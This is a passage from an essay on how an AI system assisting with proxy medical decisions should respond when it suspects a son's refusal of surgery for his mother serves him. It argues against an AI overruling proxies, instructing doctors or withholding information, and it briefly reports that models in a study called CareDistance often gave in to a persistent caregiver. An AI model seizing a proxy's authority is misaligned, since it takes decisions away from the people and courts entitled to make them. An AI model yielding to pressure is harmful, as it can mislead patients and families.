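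The body that handles the dispute depends on the country. In England, the Court of Protection can settle disagreements between families and professionals, as Derbyshire County Council's *Mental capacity* explains. In Ontario, her doctors could go to the Board. Japan's guideline recommends a committee of experts for difficult cases in which the patient has no family, according to *Forgoing life-sustaining treatment*.

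### Why the AI should not overrule the son

Now suppose the mother had given her son power of attorney over her medical care, and he still refused the surgery. The AI should tell him and the doctors that the second letter conflicts with his account, record its objection, and ask the hospital to refer the dispute. It can also refuse to help him write that she "always" opposed surgery. But it should not instruct the doctors as if it had his authority, or hide information from him to get its way.

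Most of an AI's suspicions about proxies could be wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proxy decisions serve the proxy at the represented person's expense, and that an AI flags 80 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 40 self-serving decisions and 95 honest ones, so only about 30 per cent of its flags will be correct. If each flag leads to a review, 95 families will have to answer unwelcome questions. If the AI takes over instead, 95 honest proxies will lose a decision that the person may have chosen them to make.

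If an AI had the power to overrule proxies, anyone who could control or mislead the AI could also use that power. The models in CareDistance often gave in to a caregiver who kept asking, and a hospital that disagrees with a family may also be writing the AI's instructions. A court can question the son under oath and replace him if he has abused his position. It would have much more trouble establishing why a model reached its answer, and a fault in the model could affect every patient whose hospital uses it.

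Some people would want an AI to do more. In workshops run by Sim and colleagues, participants could imagine an AI as a legal proxy that defended their earlier wishes in a family dispute, or as a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. For them, an advocate or a public guardian could approve the AI's decisions, which would give them some protection without leaving the AI in sole charge.

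An objection that only the son sees is useless, because he could delete the conversation and start again. The system therefore has to send serious objections to someone he does not control. The mother could name that person while she still has capacity, and a hospital could use an outside advocate. Everyone who uses the system should know about this from the start, so that it does not amount to secret surveillance of the family.

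### Too little protection, or too much interference?

A self-interested proxy may go ahead while an objection is waiting to be reviewed. The Office of the Public Guardian investigates concerns about attorneys and deputies in England and Wales. As demand grew, its investigations rose from 2,849 to 3,647 in a year, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2023–24*. A year later it still had a backlog, which its *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* calls a priority for the whole organisation. The National Mental Capacity Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2025* quotes the lawyer Ben Troke on a related system, the safeguards for people detained in hospitals and care homes. He wrote that it offers most people meaningful protection "only too little or too late".

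Instead of giving the AI more power, a hospital or legislature could require a short pause whenever a proxy's decision is irreversible, benefits the proxy and conflicts with something the person wrote. The AI would point out when these conditions applied, but people would make the rule and could change it. The pause would need an exception for emergencies, and it would still delay some honest families.

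Someone may choose a son as proxy because they trust his judgment, including about when to depart from their instructions. In a 1992 study, Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom their proxy should have to override their instructions if they developed advanced dementia. Thirty-nine per cent wanted to allow none, and 31 per cent wanted to allow complete freedom. An AI that held every proxy strictly to the patient's instructions would go against the wishes of the second group.

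People could state in their directive how much freedom their proxy has. If they give the proxy complete freedom, an AI should accept a wide range of the proxy's decisions, but it should still report signs of theft, because hardly anyone means to permit that.

The mother left no such statement, so the AI should start with the least intrusive step and ask her son about the second letter. He might say that she wrote it to encourage the friend, who was facing an operation. He has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, but the friend can confirm it. If the letter is then no longer evidence of the mother's wishes, the probability that she would refuse surgery returns to 82 per cent. Given the harms in the example, any probability above 75 per cent favours not operating, so the son's decision would stand.
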